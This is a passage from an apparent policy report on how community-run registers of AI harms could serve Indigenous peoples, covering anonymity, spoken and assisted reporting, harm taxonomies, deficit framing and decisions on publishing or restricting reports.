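Refusing the money would also have had drawbacks. An unfunded register cannot easily advertise its app, support distressed callers or keep experienced staff, and it depends on people's spare time to survive. Coombes told reporters that the register would "really take off" with more resources. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Data for change* (2026) recommends stable funding for communities that collect data about racism, along with Indigenous governance of data about First Peoples. Stable funding helps a register stay independent as well as plan, since a government has fewer chances to punish an unwelcome report under a five-year grant than under one it must renew every year.

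### Safespace and the friendship centres

The Canadian platform Safespace collects stories about racism in health care without asking who is telling them. Alika Lafontaine, an anaesthesiologist of Anishinaabe, Cree, Métis and Pacific Islander descent, created it with his brother. In CTV News' *Indigenous patients using new online tool to anonymously report health-care racism*, he says that many patients who complained publicly ended up on worse terms with their doctors than if they had said nothing. This is a serious risk for patients in a town with one clinic.

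Safespace began in British Columbia through friendship centres, community organisations that serve Indigenous people in towns and cities. Lafontaine chose them because people already trusted them for advocacy and support. Workers at the province's 25 centres planned workshops to introduce the tool. Users describe an experience and rate the health-care facility on a five-point scale. The BC Association of Aboriginal Friendship Centres' *Safespace Networks* says someone reviews every story to protect the teller's identity. People can report what they experienced, witnessed or heard from a relative or friend, and they can join a virtual sharing circle instead of writing.

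In Ontario, the IPHCC, an Indigenous primary health-care council, offers a hotline and an email address as well as the online form through its *Safespace Networks*. The council says Safespace does not replace formal complaints, and it advises anyone who needs to make one to ask a provider they trust for support. Keeping the two separate lets people speak without starting a dispute, but a patient might think she has made a formal complaint when she has not, and miss a legal deadline.

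CTV News reported that Safespace received about 1,500 complaints and stories in its first few months in British Columbia, many from Indigenous doctors and other health workers. Comparing this with the 118 official complaints a year that Turpel-Lafond could identify is unfair to the official system, because Safespace accepted second-hand stories and may have collected many years' worth of experiences at once. It also opened after the review had drawn public attention to the problem. Still, Safespace evidently reached people whom the complaint offices had not.

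Whether it improved their care is harder to judge. Safespace's partners say that patterns in the stories will help them press hospitals to change and help patients choose where to go, but the number of stories does not show how far they have achieved these aims. An evaluation would need to follow particular hospitals to find out whether they changed anything after seeing the patterns and whether later patients noticed.

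### Whether to ask for a name

The existing AI registers ask for different things from someone who wants to report.

| Channel | The reporter's identity | What the reporter supplies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call It Out | Name and contact details, held in confidence | An account of racism, including racism by institutions | A contribution to yearly findings |
| Safespace | Anonymous | A story, first-hand or second-hand | Evidence of patterns in health care |
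| AIAAIC | Real name and email address, held in confidence | An AI incident or controversy | A public entry, if reviewers accept it |
| AI Incident Database | Named or anonymous | A source document, usually a news article | A public entry, if editors accept it |

The two AI registers suit people who follow the news about AI. A mother whose only source is a letter from the child-welfare agency would have trouble using either, and she would have to identify the AI system herself.

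Anonymity is the best protection for someone reporting a harm. The people who run a register can promise to keep names confidential, but a court may order the names' release, and a hacker or a careless employee may expose them. Not collecting names avoids these risks. Australia has registers of both kinds, and the Racism Register, which two migrant mothers founded in 2025, takes anonymous reports, according to The Indian Sun's *Racism register launches to turn lived experiences into national evidence* (2025).

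Anonymity also has serious drawbacks. Nobody can ask the mother which agency sent the letter, tell her that another family reported the same thing, or check whether her sister has already described the case. Nor can anyone ask an anonymous reporter to consent to a new use of her account, so the people running the register must either keep to the uses she accepted at the start or do without her report.

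A return code avoids much of this loss. When the mother submits her report, the system gives her a random number that she can use later to read questions, answer them or withdraw. The register never records who she is. But people lose codes, and someone who shares a phone with a violent partner may not be able to keep one safely. Such a person might prefer to leave the phone number of a worker at a friendship centre.

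A sensible default is to make the name optional, offer everyone a code, and explain before the first question who could obtain the information. It makes sense to verify identity only when the reporter wants something that depends on it, such as help with a lawsuit or a statement published under her name. An editor still has to check anonymous stories for identifying details, as Safespace's reviewers do.

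### Speaking, writing and trusted helpers

A written form is cheap, works at any hour and gives every reporter the same questions. But it excludes people who read little, have no reliable internet connection or find it unnatural to describe a family matter by filling in boxes. Turpel-Lafond's review took submissions by toll-free phone as well as email, and Safespace's hotline and sharing circles also let people talk.

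Spoken reports need more care than written ones because a recording of someone's voice can identify her even if she gives no name. The listener should write a summary, read it back to her and delete the recording unless she wants to keep it. This takes perhaps an hour, compared with ten minutes for a web form. In a sharing circle, people may remember more as they hear others speak, and they may feel less alone. But the others in the circle learn who was harmed, and the participants' accounts are no longer independent, so an editor shouldn't count five similar stories from one circle as five separate confirmations.

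An interpreter for an Indigenous language with few speakers may well be related to the reporter or to the person she is accusing. The channel can offer a choice of interpreters, including one from another district, though some languages will have only one available. Automatic translation is a poor substitute, partly because it may send the recording to a technology company. A register that claims to respect Indigenous data sovereignty should not do this without asking. It is better to cover a few languages well, with staff who can call back, than to offer a web page in twenty languages with nobody to answer the reports.

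Trusted organisations can solve several of these problems at once. A friendship centre worker can explain the form, write down an oral account and pass it on without the person's name. The centre needs money for this work, and the worker needs training in what to promise. In British Columbia, anyone who has reason to believe that a child needs protection must report it. A worker has to explain that duty to the River mother before she tells her story, or the channel could cause the investigation she fears.

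The channel should always offer a direct route as well as the one through trusted helpers, because no organisation has everyone's trust. A centre's manager may be related to the person accused, or the centre may itself use the system that caused the harm. Some people also prefer a general service. In Turpel-Lafond's survey, only 40 percent of Indigenous respondents considered Indigenous-only services very important for improving care, far fewer than wanted a safe way to give feedback.

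### Reports that may not involve AI

People often cannot tell that software played a part in a decision, so a form that begins "Which AI system harmed you?" will deter many of them. Call It Out has a similar problem recording institutional racism. Allison and colleagues found that some people described institutional racism without recognising it or choosing that label, which made the recorded total too low. Researchers could still identify it from the descriptions.

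An AI harm channel can copy this division of work. Its questions should cover what happened, who made the decision, when the decision arrived and what reason the letter gave. They can also cover signs of automation, such as a decision within seconds, a numerical score, or an employee who said that "the computer" would not allow something. Staff then judge whether AI was involved and record their answer as confirmed, suspected or unknown. Staff may need to help the family request the agency's records quickly if the agency deletes old scores.

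People can more easily report harm from AI systems they can see. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group, has asked air travellers to describe their experience of face scans at airport security. Travellers can see the camera and report what officers told them about it. This is one of the clearer examples of community reporting about AI, but it offers little guidance on hidden scores, where the person harmed may receive only a letter.

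Accepting uncertain reports takes staff time. Suppose a channel receives 300 reports a year, spends two hours on each, and finds that 60 involve AI. That is 600 hours of work, or ten hours for every AI case. The other 240 people were also harmed, or believe they were, and should be referred elsewhere, not turned away. A channel that shares staff with an existing register of racism or a legal clinic would waste less of this work, because its partner could take up the cases that don't involve AI.

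The looser test also makes the totals easy to misuse. A company could mock a register that counted 300 "AI harms" when only 60 involved AI, so the register needs to leave suspected and unknown cases out of any count of AI incidents. Those cases are still worth keeping, because if twelve families describe the same unexplained decision, staff have a good reason to ask the agency what software it uses.

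### Protection against false reports

Open forms attract abuse. Call It Out's form required a name and contact details, yet 23 of its registrations in 2023–24 (4.8 percent) were themselves racist. Staff dealt with these by reading every entry, which is practical at about nine a week.

Stricter checks at the start could easily do more harm than good. If a demand for identity documents had deterred one in ten of the people behind the 453 valid reports, Call It Out would have lost about 45 valid reports to keep out 23 invalid ones that its staff caught anyway. An AI channel may face a worse problem, because crude racist abuse is easy to spot, whereas a false account of a competitor's product might look plausible, and a language model can write hundreds of them in an afternoon. Limiting repeated submissions and searching for near-identical wording would catch careless attempts but probably not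 a patient attacker.

It is safer to accept reports freely and demand more evidence as the consequences for others become more serious. One anonymous account is enough for staff to open a private file and look for similar cases. Several independent accounts justify a question to the agency. Before the register publicly accuses a named company or agency, it should have evidence that others can check, such as a decision letter, a procurement record or an admission. One report with a good document should be enough at that point, because a people with six affected families may never produce a fixed minimum number of reports.

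Honest mistakes are likely to be more common than lies. A family may blame software for a decision a caseworker made alone, or give the wrong date because the letter arrived late. Staff can correct the record without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and they should tell reporters at the start that an error will not count against them. Otherwise people who are unsure of the details will keep quiet, and most people are unsure when they cannot see the system.

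A trusted helper can also vouch for a report. The friendship centre worker tells the register's staff that she has met the mother and seen the agency's letter, but does not reveal the mother's name. This is better evidence than a stranger's email address and easier for the mother than an identity check. A dishonest worker could still invent cases, so staff should occasionally ask a second person at the centre to confirm a letter, with the mother's permission. Someone who cannot go to the centre will have nobody to vouch for her, but her report should still go into the private file with the rest, where a document or another family's account may later support it.

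## Classifying harms to communities

When staff accept the River mother's report, they have to label it with a type of harm and a kind of person harmed. Readers use these labels to filter entries, and analysts use them to count harms. If the register has no label for Indigenous people, her report can be completely accurate and still be missing from any count of harms to them.

The labels come from a taxonomy, a set of categories with definitions. To judge whether a taxonomy suits Indigenous peoples, a register's staff can check whether it records Indigenous status, has a category for cultural harm, and can record harm to a group as a whole. Staff can measure the harm from a shop camera that misidentifies 100 Māori customers by adding up the individual cases. But if a company sells a machine-made version of a people's sacred song, the people lose control of something that no member owns alone,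 and there may be no individual case to count.

### What four taxonomies can record

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a standard OECD form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory field for harm type offers physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and "other (specify)". The optional field for affected stakeholders offers consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, the general public and "other (specify)". It has no separate option for Indigenous peoples, although it has one for trade unions.

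The OECD's definitions are broader than its form. In its 2024 paper on terms, the OECD treats damage to a community's social fabric as harm to the public interest. It also suggests classifying harms by scope (individual, group, society and so on) and by whether their effects accumulate, but the form has no field for either.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made a harm taxonomy for AIID. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones. A tangible harm needs a victim who could in principle be identified, while for an intangible harm annotators need only be able to describe the group affected. CSET recorded three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or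 democratic norms. The taxonomy leaves out privacy and psychological harm, partly because the three chosen kinds were easier to assess, and has no category for cultural harm.

The field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* list many protected characteristics, including race, religion, citizenship, geography and veteran status, but not Indigenous status. An annotator would probably record discrimination against a Cree family as racial, although citizenship of a First Nation is also a political status. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show race as the basis of unequal treatment in 43 incidents, and national origin, citizenship or immigrant status in 12. Like other counts by race, these are too coarse to distinguish Indigenous people. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so most of the database's incidents have no CSET labels.

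Of the four taxonomies, only the one produced by volunteers working with AIAAIC names culture in a main category. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into nine types and 69 more specific harms. One broad type, "Societal and Cultural", covers harms to the functioning of societies, communities and economies. Another, autonomy, includes a group's loss of control over its identity. Annotators can select several harms for one incident and mark each as actual or potential. The volunteers tested the scheme with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, but nobody outside their group had tried it before publication. They also consulted human rights charters, but the charters they name are universal or European and do not include the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

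In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model rates each AIID incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm. Ten are based on CSET's taxonomy. The MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

| Taxonomy | Indigenous status | Cultural harm | Harm to a group as a group |
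|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting form | Only under "other (specify)" | Only under "other (specify)" | In the definitions, but not in a separate field |
| CSET taxonomy for AIID | No; race or citizenship is the nearest option | No | Partly; annotators can describe a class of people who suffered an intangible harm |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Not among the nine types, which classify harms, not people | Yes, combined with societal harm | Yes; several definitions include groups or communities |
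| MIT tracker | Not in its harm scale | No category of its own | No separate rating |

CSET is marked "partly" in the last column because its groups are mostly sets of individuals. Its examples include visitors to a park and Twitter users, who have no shared law, language or land to lose.

### The "Jarren" entry

In January 2026 AIM added an entry that fits the OECD's categories badly, *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation*. It concerns Jarren, an AI-generated wildlife presenter who looked Aboriginal. A South African content creator in New Zealand made him for social media accounts called "Bush Legend", which gained hundreds of thousands of followers. Critics called the avatar cultural appropriation and digital blackface.

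The machine-written explanation describes "cultural harm", misrepresentation of Aboriginal identity and concerns about economic exploitation. It classifies the event as an incident because of violations of rights and harm to communities. Yet the entry lists the affected stakeholders only as "Other". The OECD's form invites anyone who picks that option to specify the stakeholders, but this entry specifies none.

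An editor could reclassify it as follows:

| Field | Current label | Better label | Search that would then find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | Other | Other: Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, under a wider heading of Indigenous peoples | Harms to Aboriginal people, or to any Indigenous people |
| Harm type | Reputational; psychological; human or fundamental rights | Reputational; human or fundamental rights; economic (alleged); other: cultural | Cultural harms; economic harms |
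| Who bears the harm | No field | A people, as a group | Collective harms |
| Duration | No field | Continuing when AIM added the entry | Continuing harms |
| Community consent | No field | None, according to critics | Uses of a people's identity without consent |
| Industry, business function and AI task | Media, social platforms and marketing; marketing and advertisement; content generation | No change | No new search |

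The reputational label can stay, since a false picture of a people may change how others see them. The explanation does not mention anyone's distress, so an editor should look for evidence of distress in the news articles before keeping the psychological label. The editor should also add economic harm as an allegation, since the explanation refers to exploitation and profit.

The new stakeholder label also needs care. Jarren looked Aboriginal, but the entry does not connect him with a particular nation, so no single community authority can confirm the harm. The editor can attribute the claim to the Indigenous leaders who made it and ask an Indigenous organisation to check the wording.

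Readers can already find this entry by searching for "Indigenous" because the word is in the title, but word searches are less reliable for other entries. A search could miss a story about an algorithm that harms Sámi reindeer herders if the word "Indigenous" doesn't appear in it, and would return a story that only mentions an Indigenous minister in passing. A properly completed field would avoid both problems.

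### "Minorities", "minority groups" and "underrepresented groups"

AIID has the opposite problem, because its editors can name any harmed party and have created several labels for much the same people. It has separate pages for *Minorities*, *Minority groups* and *underrepresented groups*. *Minorities* lists two incidents, one about violent images from Microsoft's image generator and one about a false arrest after a facial recognition error. *Underrepresented groups* lists two incidents about biased image generators. All four also appear under *Minority groups*, so a reader who chose either of the other labels would miss most of the relevant entries.

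Free-text labels let editors be specific. The AIID entry on Microsoft's images also lists "Navajo people" as a harmed party, which is more informative than any option on the OECD's form. But AIID links labels when they share an incident, so a reader on the Navajo page has no obvious way to reach the entry on the Māori shopper in Rotorua. To find all harms to Indigenous peoples, the reader would have to search for each people by name.

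Librarians use an authority file, a list that gives each subject one preferred name and links it to other names and to broader headings. A register could link "Navajo people" to "Diné", the people's own name, and put both under "Indigenous peoples". The people concerned should choose the preferred name. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance defines "authority to control" as including the power to determine how data represent and identify Indigenous peoples.

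### Finding harms to workers

AIM does have a separate option for workers, but their case shows that this is not enough. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM and AIID on 1 August 2024 to see how easily a policymaker could find harms to workers, particularly in the United States.

Ledford selected American incidents in AIM since January 2023 that listed workers as affected stakeholders, which produced 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The software had marked 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all AIM incidents. The "workers" label covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems, so a union interested in the first group would have to read the entries to separate the two. Worker incidents were also concentrated in arts and entertainment, which Ledford connects with heavy coverage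 of events such as the Hollywood strikes.

AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The searches matched about 126 incidents. Ledford read these and found that 57 involved harm to workers from AI in the workplace.

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Share of results that were relevant | Share of the 57 that it found |
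|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |

No single term found even half of the 57 incidents, and the true shares are probably lower because these searches, which produced the 57, would have missed any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms. Deciding what counts as labour-related also took judgement. Ledford excluded errors in unemployment benefits, for example, because they happen outside the workplace. The AIM results may be out of date because the OECD began using language models in November 2024 to classify incidents and has been relabelling older entries.

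Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a single "Indigenous" box would be enough. It would group Jarren with a misidentified shopper and a Cree programmer who lost a job to a chatbot. A people that wanted to know about harm to its culture would still have to read every entry. The box would at least make it possible to count the entries involving Indigenous people, which no one can do now.

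### Deficit framing

Labels and descriptions can also make a community look like the cause of its own harm. Maggie Walter, a palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) sociologist, has argued that official statistics on Indigenous people mostly record disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. Even if each figure is correct, when governments collect little else, readers learn to see Indigenous people as a problem, and the data omit the governments that took their land or underfunded their schools.

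In "Suspending Damage" (2009), an open letter to communities, the Unangax̂ scholar Eve Tuck made a related argument against research that documents a community's pain in the hope that someone with power will remedy it. The remedy often doesn't come, and the community is left with a public account of itself as broken. Tuck asked communities to consider a moratorium on such research and proposed work that also takes account of people's hopes, knowledge and complexity. CARE has a similar aim in its rule against stigmatising a people or, in the words of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, portraying it "in terms of deficit".

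Tuck's criticism applies directly to a register of harms, which documents damage so that someone will act on it. A register has one advantage over a survey of poverty because its main subject is a faulty system. Its editors can therefore describe what the system did and who chose to use it, and describe the people affected only as much as needed to explain the harm.

*AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian eye-screening tool that gave many Aboriginal patients false positives. The tool was trained only on data from Chinese clinics and probably failed to allow for natural variation in the colour of the retina. An editor could describe this as a problem with Aboriginal eyes or as a problem with the training data. The other two examples in the table are hypothetical.

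| Entry that blames the community | Entry that places the cause in the system |
|---|---|
| Retinal pigmentation in Aboriginal patients led to false results from an AI eye test. | An AI eye test gave Aboriginal patients many false positives. Its training images came only from Chinese clinics. |
| Overcrowding in Indigenous homes leads to high child-risk scores. | The city's software adds risk points for each extra person in a bedroom, which raises the scores of Indigenous families where housing is scarce. |
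| Elders with strong accents struggle to use a clinic's automated phone line. | A clinic replaced its receptionist with speech software that its supplier had not tested on local speakers. |

The entries on the right are also more useful to an engineer, because they identify something to fix. But an editor needs evidence of a cause before recording it. If nobody knows what data the supplier used, the third entry should say only that the software failed to understand local speakers.

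Better wording does not fully answer Tuck's criticism. If every entry on a people's page describes an injury, the page still presents that people as damaged. Editors can add how the people responded, such as by winning a lawsuit or building a better speech tool, and can invite the people's community authority to write the introduction. They should not leave out serious harms to make the page more positive. A register can reduce deficit framing but probably cannot eliminate it, and some peoples may reasonably decide they do not want such a page.

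### Harms without a single event

A biased risk score may harm a community for years without producing a single event that a journalist could report. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues write that a child-protection AI used in New Zealand referred Māori children to protection services far more often than actual case numbers justified. They do not name the system. Researchers at the University of Auckland built the best-known New Zealand model of this kind from government records on benefits and child protection. In 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study that would have scored newborn babies, and caseworkers do not appear to have used the model. Unless someone can identify a system that was used, a register should record the reported case as a hazard, not as harm that Māori families have already suffered.

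If an agency has used such a score, the editor needs to know what "too often" means. Suppose software flags 200 of 1,000 Indigenous children and 400 of 4,000 other children. Investigators later confirm abuse or neglect for 60 of the flagged Indigenous children and 200 of the other flagged children.

- The software flagged 20 percent of Indigenous children and 10 percent of the others. This alone does not prove an error, because the two groups may face different risks.
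- Investigators did not confirm 140 of the 200 flags on Indigenous children (70 percent), compared with 200 of the 400 flags on other children (50 percent). This is stronger evidence that the score treats Indigenous families worse.

Even the second comparison depends on the investigators. If they treated crowded housing as neglect and confirmed another 40 Indigenous cases, the unconfirmed share would be 50 percent in both groups. The bias would then disappear from the figures, although more families would have suffered from it. The entry should therefore record who confirmed each case, as well as both rates and the comparison group.

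Definitions can also exclude such a system. Many risk scores use ordinary statistics, and CSET does not count statistical or rule-based formulas as AI. Its example is a kidney function formula that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients for decades. CSET accepts that the formula caused harm but does not classify it as AI harm. That boundary is reasonable for research on machine learning, but a family cannot tell from a letter which kind of formula the agency used. A register for communities should accept reports about either kind and record the method separately.

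The OECD's definition is more helpful for gradual harms because it includes a "series of events", and the OECD notes that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The MIT AI Risk Repository, by contrast, states that its scale rates individual incidents and does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many incidents. A register can record these harms by keeping one continuing entry for each system, with a start date, an end date once use stops, and links to the individual cases that families have agreed to share.

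Cultural harms often need the same treatment. Suppose online shops gradually fill with machine-written books in an endangered language, and children begin to learn invented words from them. No single book does much damage, so an editor could open an entry with the first known book and update it yearly with the number on sale and fluent speakers' assessments of whether the language has been harmed. The speakers can judge this better than the editor, though they may disagree with one another.

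### Shared categories and local ones

One objection to categories made for a single community is that they would prevent comparison with any other. If Māori editors count breaches of tapu, or sacred restrictions, and Sámi editors count damage to reindeer grazing, nobody can compare the two totals. AIID's overlapping labels for minorities suggest this risk is real when editors invent terms without coordination.

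A register can reduce the problem by combining a small core of shared fields with fields that each community defines. The OECD's form already allows something similar, since Perset and colleagues make only seven fields compulsory and expect other reporting systems to adjust the form further. A register could add two options to the core, "Indigenous peoples" and "cultural harm", and link each local term to at least one core category. A breach of tapu would count as cultural harm, while lost grazing might count as both cultural and economic.

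Suppose the Māori register contains 12 cultural harms and the Sámi register contains 7. An analyst can report 19 cultural harms across the two, but cannot say how many of them breached a sacred restriction, because only one register uses that term. The analyst also has to avoid double counting harms that fall into two categories. If the Sámi register has 7 cultural and 5 economic harms, and 4 entries are in both categories, it contains 7 + 5 − 4 = 8 entries.

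This arrangement loses some meaning, since "cultural harm" describes little of what a breach of tapu involves. A people may also refuse to link a local term to the core because it considers the translation misleading. The shared total would then be too low, and whoever publishes it should say so. These drawbacks are acceptable because the present categories, although they allow tidy comparisons, put harm to a people under "Other" with everything else that did not fit.

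Existing numbers are also harder to compare than they look. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that AIAAIC and AIID define harms differently and so produce inconsistent results. Even people who use the same definitions often disagree.

### Errors in automatic classification

The best recent evidence on such disagreement comes from a small test of MIT's tracker, reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same ten AIID incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The MIT team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels.

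Before discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity with their original instructions. The models had the most trouble with the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human standard on all five sets of categories. But the team used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test them, so the result may be too favourable. The team plans a larger study with separate test cases.

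The test shows that models can apply this taxonomy about as consistently as two experts, but it provides little evidence about harms to Indigenous peoples. The team chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of AI risk, not different communities. If 2 percent of incidents involved Indigenous people, a random sample of ten would include no such incidents 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰). The reviewers also had to rely only on the reports, to keep the comparison with the models fair. As a result, a reviewer who knew why an image was offensive to a people could not use that knowledge unless a journalist had reported it.

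A model can score well overall and still fail completely on a small group. Suppose a register has 1,000 incidents, 20 of them involving Indigenous people. A model that mislabels all 20 but correctly labels 970 of the other 980 is 97 percent accurate, yet useless to anyone looking for those 20. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time when the team repeated the test, but this does not show that its answers were correct, since a model can also repeat its mistakes consistently.

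Newer models will probably misread fewer reports, but they still can't choose the right option if the form lacks it. AIM's labels for Jarren and for the disabled people in the Bulgarian case also suggest that vague options get used for entries that need a precise one. A register can reduce these errors by having a person check every entry labelled "Other" or "General public" and requiring the model to quote the sentence that supports each label. Clear rules help human checkers too. *AI for All* offers a decision tree for identifying incidents related to diversity and inclusion, which its researchers tested with a card-sorting exercise and focus groups.

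Staff should also measure the model's errors separately for each community that wants this. Paid community members could label a sample of entries, and staff could then count the harms that members identified and the model missed. The sample should include entries the model labelled as unrelated to the community, since checking only entries already marked "Māori" would never find the ones it overlooked.

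## Publishing, restricting and withdrawing reports

Once staff have classified the River mother's report, they decide who may read it. They can publish the record, restrict it to approved readers, publish only totals, or leave it with the community. These levels of openness are called access tiers.

| Access tier | Who can learn from it | Who can be hurt by it |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Anyone, including families with the same problem and agencies about to buy the system | The person harmed, if neighbours recognise her, and the community, if readers blame it |
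| Restricted record | Approved researchers, regulators, lawyers and the nation concerned | The person harmed, if a reader leaks the record, and outsiders who never receive a warning |
| Published totals only | Anyone who wants to know how common a harm is, though not how it happened | Members of small groups, if readers can work out hidden numbers, and whole communities, through stigma |
| Record held by the community alone | The community and anyone it chooses to tell | Outsiders who use the same system, and members whose leaders want to hide abuse |

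Putting a report in the most closed tier can still hurt people. If the River Nation keeps its evidence about the risk score to itself, families in another city may face the same score without warning. Editors can put different parts of a report in different tiers, just as they can seek permission for each part from different people.

### The case for openness

A public record can reach people whom nobody thought to warn, which matters because no register could list every future buyer of a tool in advance. Suppose a clinic in Canada is about to buy the eye-screening tool that gave many Aboriginal patients false positives. If the failure is public, the clinic can ask the supplier which patients it tested the tool on. The clinic's manager won't know to ask if only approved researchers can read about the failure.

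Publication also makes it hard for a company to hide a failure. Companies report very few known AI incidents to the US securities regulator, and they can delete their own statements or pay a victim to stay silent. AIID keeps the full text of its sources, and anyone can copy the database. If a company persuaded an editor to remove an entry, copies made earlier would still contain it.

Outsiders can also check an open register's work. Ledford could measure how poorly AIID served people looking for harms to workers because the incidents were available to download. If a register restricted everything, its staff would decide who could check its work.

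Secrecy can harm the community it is supposed to protect. In *Dying in Darkness*, Schmit, O'Connell and colleagues (2025) argue that Native people die because US health agencies withhold or mask data that tribes need. They defend a "right to be counted", which they say can outweigh privacy in public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 15 states showed no American Indian or Alaska Native cases on their public dashboards.

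Their main example is a syphilis outbreak in South Dakota. State and federal agencies were reluctant to give tribes identifiable records, even though tracing contacts requires knowing who is infected. Federal investigators who came to help in 2023 didn't receive all the data they needed until November, even though it contained no names, and they finished their report in January 2024. That March, the state agreed to share identifiable data with the region's tribal epidemiology centre. In April, field teams treated 62 people, six of them pregnant, in eight days. The two visits had different tasks, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much the identifiable data helped.

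This is good evidence for giving tribes full records, but not for putting patients' names on a website. The argument about warnings doesn't justify publishing names either, because the clinic in Canada needs to know about the tool's training images, not who the patients were.

A register's claims are harder to check without details about people. A researcher testing whether a score was biased needs error rates for each community, and perhaps individual cases. Approved researchers can see these under an agreement, but staff might refuse a hostile researcher. Someone outside the staff should therefore decide on access requests, and the register should publish each refusal with the reason. Scrutiny would still be weaker than with open data.

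### The Barrow alcohol study

The best-known warning against careless publicity comes from Barrow, Alaska (now Utqiaġvik). In 1979 the regional government, the North Slope Borough, commissioned a study of alcohol abuse there through a consulting firm. *Misalliances in the Barrow Alcohol Study* (Foulks, 1989) describes the study from inside the research team. The researchers interviewed 88 Iñupiat residents, and 41 percent of them, about 36 people, considered themselves excessive drinkers.

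The consulting firm and the research centre issued a press release in mid-January 1980. On 22 January the *New York Times* ran the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos", and a wire story carried the subheading "What We Have Here is a Society of Alcoholics". Nobody named any interviewees, but the label applied to everyone in town, including people who did not drink. The borough said the release had done irreparable harm, and the Director of Public Safety, who had supported the study, lost his job.

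In Foulks's account, the researchers presented their results, with translation, to a steering committee of Iñupiat leaders in November 1979, though younger leaders were mostly absent. The committee endorsed a town meeting, but the organisers scheduled it for 24 January, two days after the headlines, so most residents probably learned of the findings from the news. Later accounts, including *Sobriety and alcohol use among rural Alaska Native elders* and the University of Washington's, usually simplify this sequence and say that the press heard the findings before the community did. Foulks had an interest in showing that the team consulted someone, but also admits that the team wrongly took its two local committees to represent public opinion.

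Some local officials had wanted publicity. The consulting firm hoped it would "shock the Inupiat into action", and the borough's health director asked the researchers for numbers that would startle the community. In a reply, Beauvais (1989) criticised the release as an attempt to force change through embarrassment and suggested that local working groups could have used the results instead.

The study's accuracy is disputed. A University of Alaska professor whom the borough hired to review it found the figures on alcohol consumption invalid and called the estimates of intoxication "ludicrous". Wolf (1989) accepted the baseline data but objected that the study treated Barrow as unusual, when communities throughout Alaska had the same problem. More accurate statistics would not have prevented the stigma, because a correct figure for one town can still mislead readers who see no figures for other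 towns.

An AI incident register could repeat the mistake by publishing an entry on a risk score that flags many families in one town. Before publishing, the editor can show the draft to the community authority and offer to hold an open meeting. The entry should include comparable figures for other places and the community's reply, because most readers will not see a reply published a week later.

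### The Burundi water project is fictional

*In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) describes another supposed case, in which a European charity collected data on access to drinking water in Burundi and put a community at risk by publishing geographic locations. It even discusses Burundi's data protection law. A summary of that work with the same title (Roberts, 2024) repeats the story.

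The project is fictional. Both accounts cite *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues, 2021), which describes an invented charity, DrinkUS, working in an imaginary country, "Buranda". The researchers based this and other stories on interviews with ten African data experts, and used a problem only if it came up in at least three interviews.

In the story, DrinkUS pays people the equivalent of $5 to answer a survey, combines their answers with health ministry data, and publishes predictions of where water-related disease is likely. Many residents belong to marginalised ethnic groups, so publishing the locations exposes them as a group even though no one is named. The charity also shares survey data with the government, but residents cannot easily get their own data back.

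The interviews are reasonable evidence that African data experts worry about such harms, but they do not show how often the harms occur. Nobody should cite the story as something that happened to a real community. The mistake also supports the case for openness, because anyone can read the original paper and correct the error. An editor who relied on the later summary could easily have recorded a fictional event as an incident, so editors should trace a case to its earliest account before publishing it.

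### How readers recover hidden numbers

Readers can sometimes use published totals to work out what an editor hid, as they could have with the Coast Nation's count in the hotline example. The same could happen if a register reports AI harms in a town of 400 people and hides any count below five.

| Decision that caused the harm | Harms |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 6 |
| Policing | 5 |
| Child protection | Hidden |
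| Total | 14 |

The published categories add up to 11, so the hidden number is 14 − 11 = 3. Neighbours who know of two investigated families can now try to guess the third.

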